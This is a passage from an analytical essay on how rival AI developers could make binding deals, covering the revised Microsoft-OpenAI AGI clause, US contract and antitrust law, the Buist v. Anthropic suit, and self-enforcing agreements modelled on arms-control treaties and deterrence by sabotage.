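The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and a full agreement in October (OpenAI, 2025). Under the agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would now cover systems built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

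Microsoft supported the restructuring and received a stake of about 27% in the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could buy computing power elsewhere without first offering the business to Microsoft, but it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI on its own or with other companies. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do this before OpenAI declared AGI, the models would be subject to compute thresholds far above the size of the systems then used to train the leading models.

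The panel made it harder for OpenAI to invoke the AGI clause, but the new dates also made the clause less important. Under the 2019 contract, AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to new technology. Under the new one, Microsoft would keep the right to use OpenAI's model weights until 2032, whatever the panel found. OpenAI classed research methods separately, and Microsoft would have lost access to those three years early if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027. Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's new revenue.

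The research rights did cover models that OpenAI used only internally, which might be the most powerful ones. But these rights were already difficult to enforce. The Decoder reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, had complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't sharing what it owed. Microsoft's staff had struggled to understand how OpenAI trained its models to reason step by step, and without knowing the method, Microsoft couldn't easily prove that OpenAI had withheld it.

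The announcement didn't explain who would choose the panel, what evidence it would see or how it would interpret the definition. The panel would also have had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. This mattered less than it would in a safety agreement, because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it. Microsoft had a reason to argue for a strict standard, since any delay would prolong its exclusive rights and its share of revenue.

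Neither chief executive seemed to think much of AGI as a concept, though their contract relied on it. In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. Around the time of the new agreement, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and would define what this meant when the time came.

### Amazon's investment and the end of the clause

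On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and would become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft also kept its exclusive licence and its share of revenue, including revenue from OpenAI's deals with other cloud companies.

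The Amazon deal still caused friction. The joint statement specified that only Microsoft would host "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, even for requests that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. With stateless access, the system handles each request without remembering previous ones. Agents usually need to remember what they have done, so the companies could easily disagree about which services the rule covered. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

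Two months after the joint statement, on 27 April, the companies announced another amendment. OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft's licence would continue until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement didn't mention AGI, but Willison and Foley both concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

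OpenAI gave up its chance to stop the payments early by reaching AGI, and Microsoft accepted a limit on how much it could receive. The cap is $38 billion, and OpenAI will reach it around 2028, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). If that is right, a finding of AGI would have saved OpenAI money only if it came before then. At the 20% rate reported in 2025, Microsoft would receive $38 billion from $190 billion of revenue.

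The terms don't seem to have changed again by late 2026. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a new revision in July, but it lists the April terms. In October, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) described the relationship as less exclusive but still very lucrative for Microsoft, which had made about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in three months, almost 11% of its revenue.

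### Why the companies dropped it

The timing suggests that commercial needs were the immediate cause of the amendment. In February, the companies reaffirmed the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. Neither had publicly changed by April, but OpenAI now had a large deal with Amazon that conflicted with Microsoft's exclusive rights. The amendment removed the legal risk this conflict created, as Index.vn reported. In March, OpenAI had told investors that its dependence on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" was a risk, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*.

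The need for other cloud providers doesn't fully explain the change, because the companies could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and still made the revenue payments depend on AGI. Noles (2026) argues in *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* that investors dislike this kind of ambiguity and that OpenAI became easier to value without it. An investor can estimate what OpenAI will owe under a fixed percentage and a cap, but not when a panel will decide that OpenAI has built AGI. OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public in June, six weeks after the change (Fortune, 2026).

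Microsoft's behaviour in 2025 is further evidence that verification was a problem. Microsoft made deleting the clause one of its main demands, although it had little reason to object to a right that would probably never take effect if Nadella really thought AGI was far off. A natural explanation is that Microsoft was less worried about AGI than about OpenAI declaring it. If Microsoft thought there was a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 but a 50% chance that OpenAI would successfully declare it, its expected loss from the clause would be ten times what its forecast of the technology alone implied. Nadella may also have been less sceptical in private, in which case Microsoft had reason to worry about AGI itself as well.

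The panel was meant to make declarations more trustworthy, but it was never used, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Most likely, the difficulty of verifying AGI made the clause a nuisance to both companies, but they tolerated it until the Amazon deal forced them to renegotiate. By then the clause was also easier to remove, because the October agreement had already tied most of Microsoft's rights to dates.

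### Lessons for rival developers

The new contract is still conditional, because OpenAI stops paying when it reaches the cap, which will happen sooner if its technology is very successful. Like the original clause, the cap limits how much Microsoft can take if OpenAI's work becomes enormously valuable, but an accountant can check whether OpenAI has reached it. Aster and Birch could likewise use terms based on money already earned to avoid some disputes about what a system can do. This would suit a disagreement about profits much better than one about safety, since a dangerous system can sell well.

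Microsoft and OpenAI had an easier problem than two rivals would. They began as an investor and a supplier of technology, and only later competed for the same customers. By October 2025, Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI. If a finding of AGI had saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's stake could have gained up to about $270 million, offsetting part of the lost payments. Aster and Birch would have no such offset unless they bought shares in each other.

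The clause mostly concerned licences and money. None of the announced terms would have let Microsoft stop OpenAI from building or releasing a dangerous system, and a finding of AGI wouldn't have transferred control of OpenAI's research to anyone. The October agreement required "appropriate safety guardrails" for Microsoft's use of models built after AGI, but the companies didn't specify these in their announcement. The companies struggled to agree on a trigger for payments, and would probably have found it even harder to agree on one that decided who ran the system.

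OpenAI originally presented the exclusion of AGI as a way to protect the public, but the public had no say in whether to keep it. OpenAI accepted the profit test when it needed capital in 2023, gave Microsoft rights to systems built after AGI when it needed approval for its restructuring in 2025, and gave up the remaining condition when it needed other cloud providers in 2026. Each change may have been reasonable for both companies. If Aster and Birch want a clause to protect people outside the deal, they should agree that it can't be removed without the consent of someone who represents those people.

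## What courts and competition law would allow

Suppose Aster and Birch are both American companies. Birch refuses to hand over the joint system after a failed test, and Aster sues. Contract law determines whether the promise binds Birch and what Aster can get for the breach. Competition law may make the whole deal illegal.

### Terms a court can apply

A court can enforce a promise only if it can tell what the promise requires. O'Keefe compares two American publishing cases. In one, the parties had promised to market books with "due professional skill and competence", and the court enforced this because it could look at how other publishers worked. In the other, an author and a publisher had promised to use their best efforts to agree on renewing their contract. The court refused to enforce that promise because it had nothing to measure their efforts against.

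A promise to run an AI system "safely" could fail for the same reason, since AI developers have few settled professional standards that a judge could apply. Naming a particular examiner and test would help. A promise to "agree on a fair division of control once AGI arrives" probably wouldn't be binding, because American courts don't enforce agreements to agree.

Each company also has to give something, which lawyers call consideration, in return for the other's promise. Exchanging conditional promises is enough, even if only one company ever has to act on its promise. A developer that only announces it will share power if it wins may not have made a contract.

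Companies can promise rights they don't own yet, but the wording can determine who gets them. A Stanford University researcher once signed a form agreeing to assign future inventions to the university, and later signed another with the words "do hereby assign" in favor of a biotech company, Cetus. In 2009, a federal appeals court held that the invention in dispute had gone to Cetus, because the second form transferred it as soon as it existed, while Stanford had only a promise. Aster should therefore ask Birch for the transfer itself, conditional on the test result, instead of a promise to transfer the rights later. A share of future profits is simpler to promise, but if Birch went bankrupt, Aster would have to claim alongside the other creditors unless it had taken security over Birch's assets.

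### What directors can sign away

Directors must act in their own company's interests. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judges rarely second-guess a decision if the directors were well informed, acted in good faith and had nothing personal to gain. Birch's directors could easily defend signing the bet, since they expected 27 from it and only 20 from an even split.

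Handing over the company's most valuable asset after losing would be harder to defend. The contract would still bind Birch, but Birch might argue that it was never valid. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1994, in a dispute over the sale of Paramount, that a contract can't require directors to neglect their duties. Shareholders must also approve a sale of substantially all of a company's assets. Aster could weaken both arguments by insisting that Birch's shareholders vote on the deal before the test.

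Promises to outsiders are harder to justify to shareholders. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a pledge to give away extreme profits, and Bova and colleagues later added this pledge to the race model. For example, a company might give away nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and 20% of profits above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion.

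The obvious legal objection is that this money belongs to the shareholders. Delaware law allows companies to make charitable donations, but judges expect them to be reasonable in size. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues reply that the pledge costs little when the company makes it and can earn goodwill from employees, customers and governments immediately. If the chance of owing $209 billion were one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $209 million. At one in ten it would be about $21 billion, which is much harder to justify as public relations, so companies have another reason to sign early, while the chance of owing the money is low.

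The reply is weaker if directors openly put the public ahead of shareholders. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled against the directors of the classified-ads site Craigslist, who had tried to protect its public-service culture from a shareholder, eBay. The court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't pursue a mission that rejects making money for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more freedom because they must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

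Someone also has to be able to enforce the clause. A charity that never signed it might have no right to sue, so developers could make the charity a party to the contract. They could also count the profits of the whole corporate group, in case a company tries to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary. Even then, the clause would redistribute only money, and the winner would keep control of the AI system.

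### When a court would excuse the loser

Birch might ask a judge to cancel the contract because Birch had misjudged its safety methods. American law allows this for some mistakes that both sides share. In 1887, a Michigan court let a farmer keep a cow he had sold cheaply because he and the buyer had both thought she was barren when she was pregnant. But two years earlier, a Wisconsin court had refused to undo the $1 sale of a stone that turned out to be a diamond worth about $700. Both sides had agreed to that sale without knowing what the stone was.

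The bet between Aster and Birch is more like the sale of the stone. Both companies knew that they didn't know whether the methods worked, and the purpose of the contract was to allocate that risk. Birch would have a better case if both had believed that the test measured something it didn't.

Courts can also excuse a party when something happens that both sides had assumed wouldn't. O'Keefe describes two versions of this rule: impracticability, where the event makes a promise extremely difficult to carry out, and frustration, where it destroys the main purpose of the deal. Extra cost is rarely enough to excuse a party. In one of O'Keefe's examples, war closes the Suez Canal while a ship is carrying wheat from Texas to Iran, which lengthens the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000. The shipowner still has to deliver at the agreed price.

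The shipowner is excused, however, if rebels are threatening to sink every ship bound for the port, because the voyage would put other people at risk. Birch could argue similarly if Aster had lost the ability to secure the model and handing it over might cause a disaster. Birch would also have a defence if the government prohibited the transfer. But it would have to show that it hadn't caused the problem and had made reasonable efforts to overcome it.

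O'Keefe also discusses an economic theory under which the loss should fall on whoever could more easily have prevented it or insured against it. If Birch's own methods fail, that is probably Birch. Companies can replace these default rules with their own list of excuses, known as a force majeure clause. Aster might want the clause to state that neither a technical breakthrough nor a change in the companies' relative strength is an excuse, since the deal is meant to cover those events.

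States have a similar rule for treaties, but according to O'Keefe, nobody has ever used it successfully in court. So a government that signed a deal about AI could not rely on a judge to release it from the deal if AI changed the world more than expected.

### Leaving some decisions until later

O'Keefe mainly recommends binding the parties now to accept certain decisions that someone will make later, when more is known. One of the five tools O'Keefe proposes, rules that excuse a party after drastic changes, partly does this. The other four are options, flexible standards, renegotiation clauses and rulings by outsiders.

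An option keeps an offer open. Someone might pay $100 today for the right to buy land for $5,000 within the next thirty days. Similarly, Aster could pay Birch now for the right to buy half the votes in the joint project at a fixed price within sixty days of a failed test. The terms are precise enough for a court to enforce, and Aster can wait for the result before deciding. But Aster can only choose whether to buy on the agreed terms, so an option doesn't help with possibilities the companies never considered.

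Flexible standards and renegotiation clauses cover more possibilities, but they make it harder to predict what a court will do. A duty to renegotiate requires a serious attempt to reach agreement, but some tribunals have held that a party can fail to agree without breaching that duty. O'Keefe, like Dewatripont and colleagues, would therefore fix in advance what happens if the talks fail, for instance by requiring a large payment from the side that has become stronger.

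Outsiders can rule on questions that the contract leaves open. An expert's decision can be quick and binding, but if Birch ignores it, Aster needs a court or an arbitrator to enforce it. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, makes arbitrators' awards easier to enforce abroad. O'Keefe advises against naming the expert in advance, since that person may have died, retired or acquired a conflict of interest by the time a dispute arises. The contract can instead name a body to choose the expert.

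Construction companies often appoint a dispute board, usually three neutral experts, at the start of a project, so the board already knows the project when something goes wrong. The contract can make the board's decisions binding until an arbitrator reviews them. This arrangement would suit Aster and Birch well because, if the board could transfer control within days of a failed test, Birch would have to argue its appeal without control of the system and would gain nothing by delaying.

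### Control or compensation

If Aster wins its case, an American court would usually award it money. Judges order a party to carry out its promise only when money would be an inadequate substitute, as it might well be for a unique AI system. They have sometimes forced companies to complete very large transactions. In 2001, a Delaware judge ordered the meat company Tyson to go through with its purchase of a rival, IBP. In 2022, Twitter sought the same kind of order against Elon Musk, who completed his purchase of the company before the trial.

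Those deals needed little more than money and signatures. Judges are reluctant to make people work for someone against their will, or to supervise a complicated relationship for years, so a judge could order Birch to hand over shares, passwords and a copy of the model, but would struggle to make its engineers explain how everything works. Aster and Birch could make the judge's job easier by placing the system in a jointly owned company and leaving the voting shares with a trustee, who would transfer them after the test. Delaware also has a fast procedure for disputes over who a company's rightful directors are.

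Damages are a poor substitute for control. Aster would have to prove its losses with reasonable certainty, which would be hard because nobody knows the market price of the right to stop a dangerous system. By the time a court decided, Birch might also be so far ahead that it could easily pay the damages or ignore the judgment.

This affects whether Aster should sign. Suppose Birch will refuse to hand over control after a failed test, and a court will force it to do so in time with probability p. If late damages are worth nothing to Aster, it values the bet at 0.9 × 30 × p, or 27p. That beats an even split, worth 20, only if p is above about 74%. If late damages would be worth 10 to Aster, p still has to be above about 61%.

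### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the best-known case over an AI company's promises, ended without a ruling on whether those promises were binding. Fortune (2025) reports that Musk gave OpenAI around $45 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. He later claimed that OpenAI and its founders had betrayed its mission by turning it into a profit-making business. A central question was whether his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money only for the agreed charitable purpose.

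In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion before a trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her view that the existence of a trust was "a toss-up" and that emails between the founders, "though highly suggestive", weren't enough. Courthouse News reported that she saw some evidence that OpenAI's leaders had sought Musk's money on the basis of specific commitments.

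In January 2026, the judge in Musk's suit over OpenAI's for-profit conversion allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust to go to trial, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported. The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

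The case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a signed contract between two companies, because Musk was relying largely on emails and conversations. But it shows that a change Aster was disputing could be completed well before a verdict. The judge refused to stop the conversion in March 2025, OpenAI completed it in October, and the verdict came the following May. A similar fourteen-month wait would be a serious problem for Aster if control of a rapidly improving system were at stake.

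Musk lost because he sued too late, and a developer in a long agreement could make the same mistake. He had three years to bring his claim for breach of charitable trust, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. If Birch gradually stopped keeping its promises, Aster might not know when to sue. Regular written statements of compliance would make it clearer when each breach occurred. Delaware law also lets the parties to a large contract extend the deadline to up to 20 years.

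### Agreements between competitors

Even a perfectly drafted contract can be illegal if the parties are competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up markets as illegal in themselves, and don't consider arguments that a particular one was beneficial. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking how much the agreement harms competition, what benefits it brings and whether the parties could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

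An agreement to slow down AI development resembles a limit on output, although it limits improvement rather than quantity. In a close precedent from 1969, the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. They settled without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on whether a joint slowdown is illegal in itself. The carmakers' alleged delay also made the public less safe, whereas AI developers would argue that their slowdown makes it safer.

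An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Aster and Birch would have the same problem if they argued that they should stop racing because it is dangerous. They would do better to show that a narrow rule, such as testing each model before release, makes their products more reliable and leaves them free to compete on everything else.

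The agreements discussed so far carry very different risks:

| Agreement between Aster and Birch | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Use the same outside safety test, with each free to decide what to do next | Rule of reason, with a fairly good chance of being legal |
| Build one joint system | Review as a merger or joint venture, with more risk if they stop competing elsewhere |
| Let each delay the other's releases | High risk, because it limits what customers can buy |
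| Share the winner's profits after a race | High risk, because it reduces each company's reason to compete |

Sharing the prize could create a legal problem for contingent agreements. In the earlier model, sharing a third of the prize made the race safe because it made winning less valuable. In 1969, the US Supreme Court condemned an agreement between two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that included pooling their profits, partly because pooling reduces the incentive to compete. Congress passed an exemption for struggling newspapers the following year. Aster and Birch might need a similar exemption for their best deal.

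The loser could also use competition law to escape the bet. American courts won't order a company to carry out a promise that violates the Sherman Act, so Birch could sign the contract, lose the bet and then argue that the contract was illegal. Even if Birch had only a 30% chance of winning that argument, the value of the bet to Aster would fall from 27 to about 19, which is less than Aster would get from an even split. Aster should therefore want official approval before it signs, rather than after the test.

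EU rules are similar but more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control" technical development, and makes them automatically void. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

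An agreement can be exempt from the prohibition if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Until 2004, companies could ask the Commission for an individual exemption. They must now judge for themselves whether they qualify. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the Commission has since created only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors, and it covers sustainability. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but that is much weaker protection. An American waiver wouldn't help a developer that also sells its models in Europe.

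### Buist v. Anthropic

The first large test of how competition law applies to an AI slowdown began on 18 September 2026, when four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the United States. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress, which makes a subscription less valuable. They are asking the court to stop the slowdown and award them three times their losses, which is standard in such cases.

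The complaint's evidence comes from the companies' public statements, not leaked documents. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

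The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made a joint commitment, and public agreement with an essay may not be enough. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't sufficient by itself. Each company might sincerely think that the industry should slow down and still decide its own pace. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, made a more damaging statement when he said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Whether this helps the plaintiffs depends on what the companies were working on. A common approach to safety testing would be much easier to defend than a limit on how fast models improve.

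The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something. This could be difficult if the companies kept releasing better models, or if a slower release prevented a failure that would have hurt the same customers. News outlets haven't reported any ruling in the case, so the complaint shows that a slowdown can lead to a lawsuit, but not whether a slowdown is illegal.

### Asking for a waiver

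Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Stan reports that the lawsuit cites both statements, using the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

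If courts accepted that reasoning, cautious companies would have a reason not to ask for permission. But the two statements may refer to different things. A waiver for conversations would let engineers compare dangerous behaviour in their models, while an agreement on pace would need much broader protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which suggests they have asked for more than Amodei's essay did, or that officials understood their request that way.

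Either kind of exemption faces political resistance. Senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and permission to agree on limits, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. People who use the term "moat-digging" share his suspicion that leading companies want to keep smaller rivals out.

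In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, competition experts discussed whether agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

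The experts disagreed about how far existing law can take safety into account. One thought that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected that regulators, and perhaps courts, should not weigh a loss of competition against benefits of a different kind. On that view, guidance could clarify which agreements don't restrict competition much, but it couldn't make a harmful restriction legal on the grounds that it also prevented a disaster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, published the answers without names, so they are better evidence of the main arguments than of what most specialists think.

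A review letter would also leave some risk, because it states how the department intends to act but doesn't prevent customers from suing. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. For example, companies that register a joint research project with the authorities are guaranteed the rule of reason and can't be made to pay triple damages. This would help Aster and Birch if they developed a test together, but it wouldn't cover a promise to stop other research.

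### People outside the deal

A contract between Aster and Birch can't impose duties on outsiders, but it could determine, without their consent, who controls a technology that their jobs, safety and governments depend on. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the lawsuit against Anthropic and its rivals, calls such arrangements "private self-serving agreements". Both companies could also gain at outsiders' expense, for example by dividing up profits that competition would have passed on to customers.

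Outsiders have few ways to object in court. Competition law protects them mainly as customers, so the subscribers in California are complaining that AI will improve too slowly. Someone who lives near a data centre, doesn't use chatbots and fears that AI is improving too fast has no similar claim. A judge could refuse to enforce a contract that violates public policy, but only after one of the companies had sued over it.

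Aster and Birch can reply that outsiders have no say in a race either. If the companies compete without a deal, one of them may end up controlling everything, and in the earlier model there is a 50% chance of disaster on the way. An agreement that removes that danger benefits almost everyone, including outsiders. This is a good defence of sharing the prize, but not of every contract the companies might prefer to a race. It doesn't justify a clause giving one of them unlimited control after a test if they could just as easily have agreed to limit what the winner may do.

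Government supervision could address more of the objection. The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the agreement have a defence against competition claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI could give Aster and Birch legal protection in exchange for publishing their terms. It could also make the deal easier to enforce, because Birch would be defying a government as well as a rival if it broke the deal.

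Officials may be no better at representing the public. They could favour the largest companies, lose interest after an election or want control of the system for themselves. One of the Chamber's experts supported official guidance but had little confidence in today's competition authorities. American approval would also give no voice to people in other countries, who would have to live with the result.

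Supervision is therefore most useful if it limits the government as well as the companies. The terms could let new developers join and prevent both the winner and the supervising government from using the system to escape elections and courts. Aster and Birch would have less control to divide, but a judge would have better reasons to uphold their agreement.

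## What could hold a deal together without a court

A judgment may come too late to stop Birch, and competition law may make the contract void. Aster and Birch would then need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each prefers to keep even though no outside body enforces it. A company will keep such a deal as long as the cooperation it would lose is worth more to it than what it would gain by cheating once.

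### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose the companies stay separate and agree to limit how fast they train new models. Each quarter is worth 10 to each company if both respect the limit, but only 6 if the deal collapses and they race. A company that secretly exceeds the limit gets 18 for one quarter, then its rival finds out and the race begins. Both companies discount payoffs by 10% per quarter.

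Birch would gain 8 by cheating and lose 4 in every later quarter. Those losses are worth 4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 36 today, so Birch keeps its promise. Over the whole future, keeping the deal is worth 100 to Birch and cheating is worth 72. The race doesn't have to be permanent to deter Birch. Birch would lose 9.8 in a race lasting three quarters, which is more than it gained by cheating. A short punishment is also easier to believe, because Aster suffers from the race too.

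Now suppose that working in secret for one quarter also gives Birch a chance q of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If it succeeds, Birch gets 18 a quarter forever, worth 180 in total, because Aster can no longer punish it. The expected value of cheating is therefore 180q + 72(1 − q).

| Chance that cheating gives a decisive lead | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|
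| 0% | 72 | 100 |
| 10% | 83 | 100 |
| 26% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 126 | 100 |
| 100% | 180 | 100 |

Birch does better by cheating if its chance of success is above about 26%. Harsher punishment helps only up to a point, because it affects only a cheater that fails. Even if Aster could reduce Birch's income to zero after a failed attempt, Birch would still cheat if that chance were above about 51%.

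Even when neither company is close to such a lead, the deal can fail if both expect the game to end soon. Suppose there is a 30% chance each quarter that a third developer wins and leaves them both with nothing. The cooperation Birch would lose by cheating is then worth 6.8, less than the 8 it would gain.

Forethought lists three conditions for this kind of cooperation: each side can see enough of the other's capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both sides care enough about the future. Slow detection alone can ruin the deal. If Aster took a year to notice the cheating, Birch would collect the extra 8 four times, and cheating would benefit it even with no chance of a decisive lead.

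### Growing in step

Rivals could meet these conditions by growing at the same rate, so that neither could win through a single breach. Forethought compares this with the treaties from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and their successors, the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Each side watched the other by satellite, and START added inspections on the ground.

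The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might have been more willing to attack first, so both sides agreed to remain vulnerable. Forethought suggests that AI rivals might likewise leave each other a way to disable their systems. A company would then need a much larger lead before breaking the deal was worthwhile.

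The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, while it was still under construction, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. Such a station takes years to build, so the United States had plenty of time to respond. An AI developer could secretly advance by using a better training method, which satellites can't see. If each quarter of secret work added ten percentage points to Birch's chance of a decisive lead, Aster would have to catch it within one quarter for the deal to hold. If secret work didn't raise that chance, the deal could survive three quarters of undetected cheating.

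The ABM Treaty also shows that an agreement can end when the balance behind it disappears. The United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the American government wanted defences against other countries.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has used the same precedent to argue for a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his view that Cold War limits on missiles reduced the potential for destruction but preserved each country's deterrent. He thinks that slowing from an extreme pace to a merely fast one would sacrifice little strategic advantage. This is reasonable if both sides slow down, but a country that slows alone could lose its deterrent.

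### Threats to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher way to stop a rival from breaking away, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. The sabotage might start with covert interference and go as far as attacks on data centres. Neither state would make the attempt because each would expect the other to respond this way.

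Unlike most threats of punishment, this one becomes more believable as the stakes rise, because a state that expects to lose everything has little reason to hold back. It can also deter cheating without working every time. In the example above, if a secret project would otherwise have a 50% chance of producing a decisive lead, a rival that could stop about half of such projects would remove the incentive to cheat.

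The rival still has to recognise the attempt in time, and nothing clearly separates a bid for dominance from ordinary progress. If there were a 5% chance each quarter that one side attacked by mistake, the chance of three years without such an attack would be only 54%. The threat of attack also makes inspection harder. Aster could use a list of Birch's data centres to check the deal, but could also use it to choose targets, so Birch has a reason to keep some of them secret.

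Companies can't legally sabotage each other's computers, but Aster and Birch could both rent computing power from a supplier that promises to cut off whichever of them breaks the deal. The supplier, however, would lose one of its largest customers by keeping that promise, and it might also own shares in that company.

### Pledging money or shares

Birch could make its promise more believable by depositing something valuable that it would forfeit if it cheated. Suppose cheating has a 50% chance of producing a decisive lead, which makes it worth 126 to Birch, compared with 100 for the deal. A deposit of 26 would be enough if Birch was sure to lose it by cheating. But a company with a decisive lead could probably take its deposit back or do without it. If the loss hurts Birch only when the attempt fails, the deposit has to be 52. With a 70% chance of success, it would have to be 159, which is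 more than the deal is worth to Birch.

Forethought also points out that an escrow account can't hold wealth that nobody has yet. The money Birch can spare today may be trivial compared with what it would gain by winning. Shares are better because their value rises if the company wins. If Aster held a fifth of Birch's shares, it would have a claim on a fifth of its profits if Birch won. However, Aster would have no control over the AI system, and a winner beyond the reach of the courts could refuse to pay dividends.

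For smaller breaches, a neutral agent similar to the trustee for the joint system could hold the pledged shares and transfer them when an inspector reported a breach. Birch, not Aster, would then have to go to court.

### AI systems that carry out the deal

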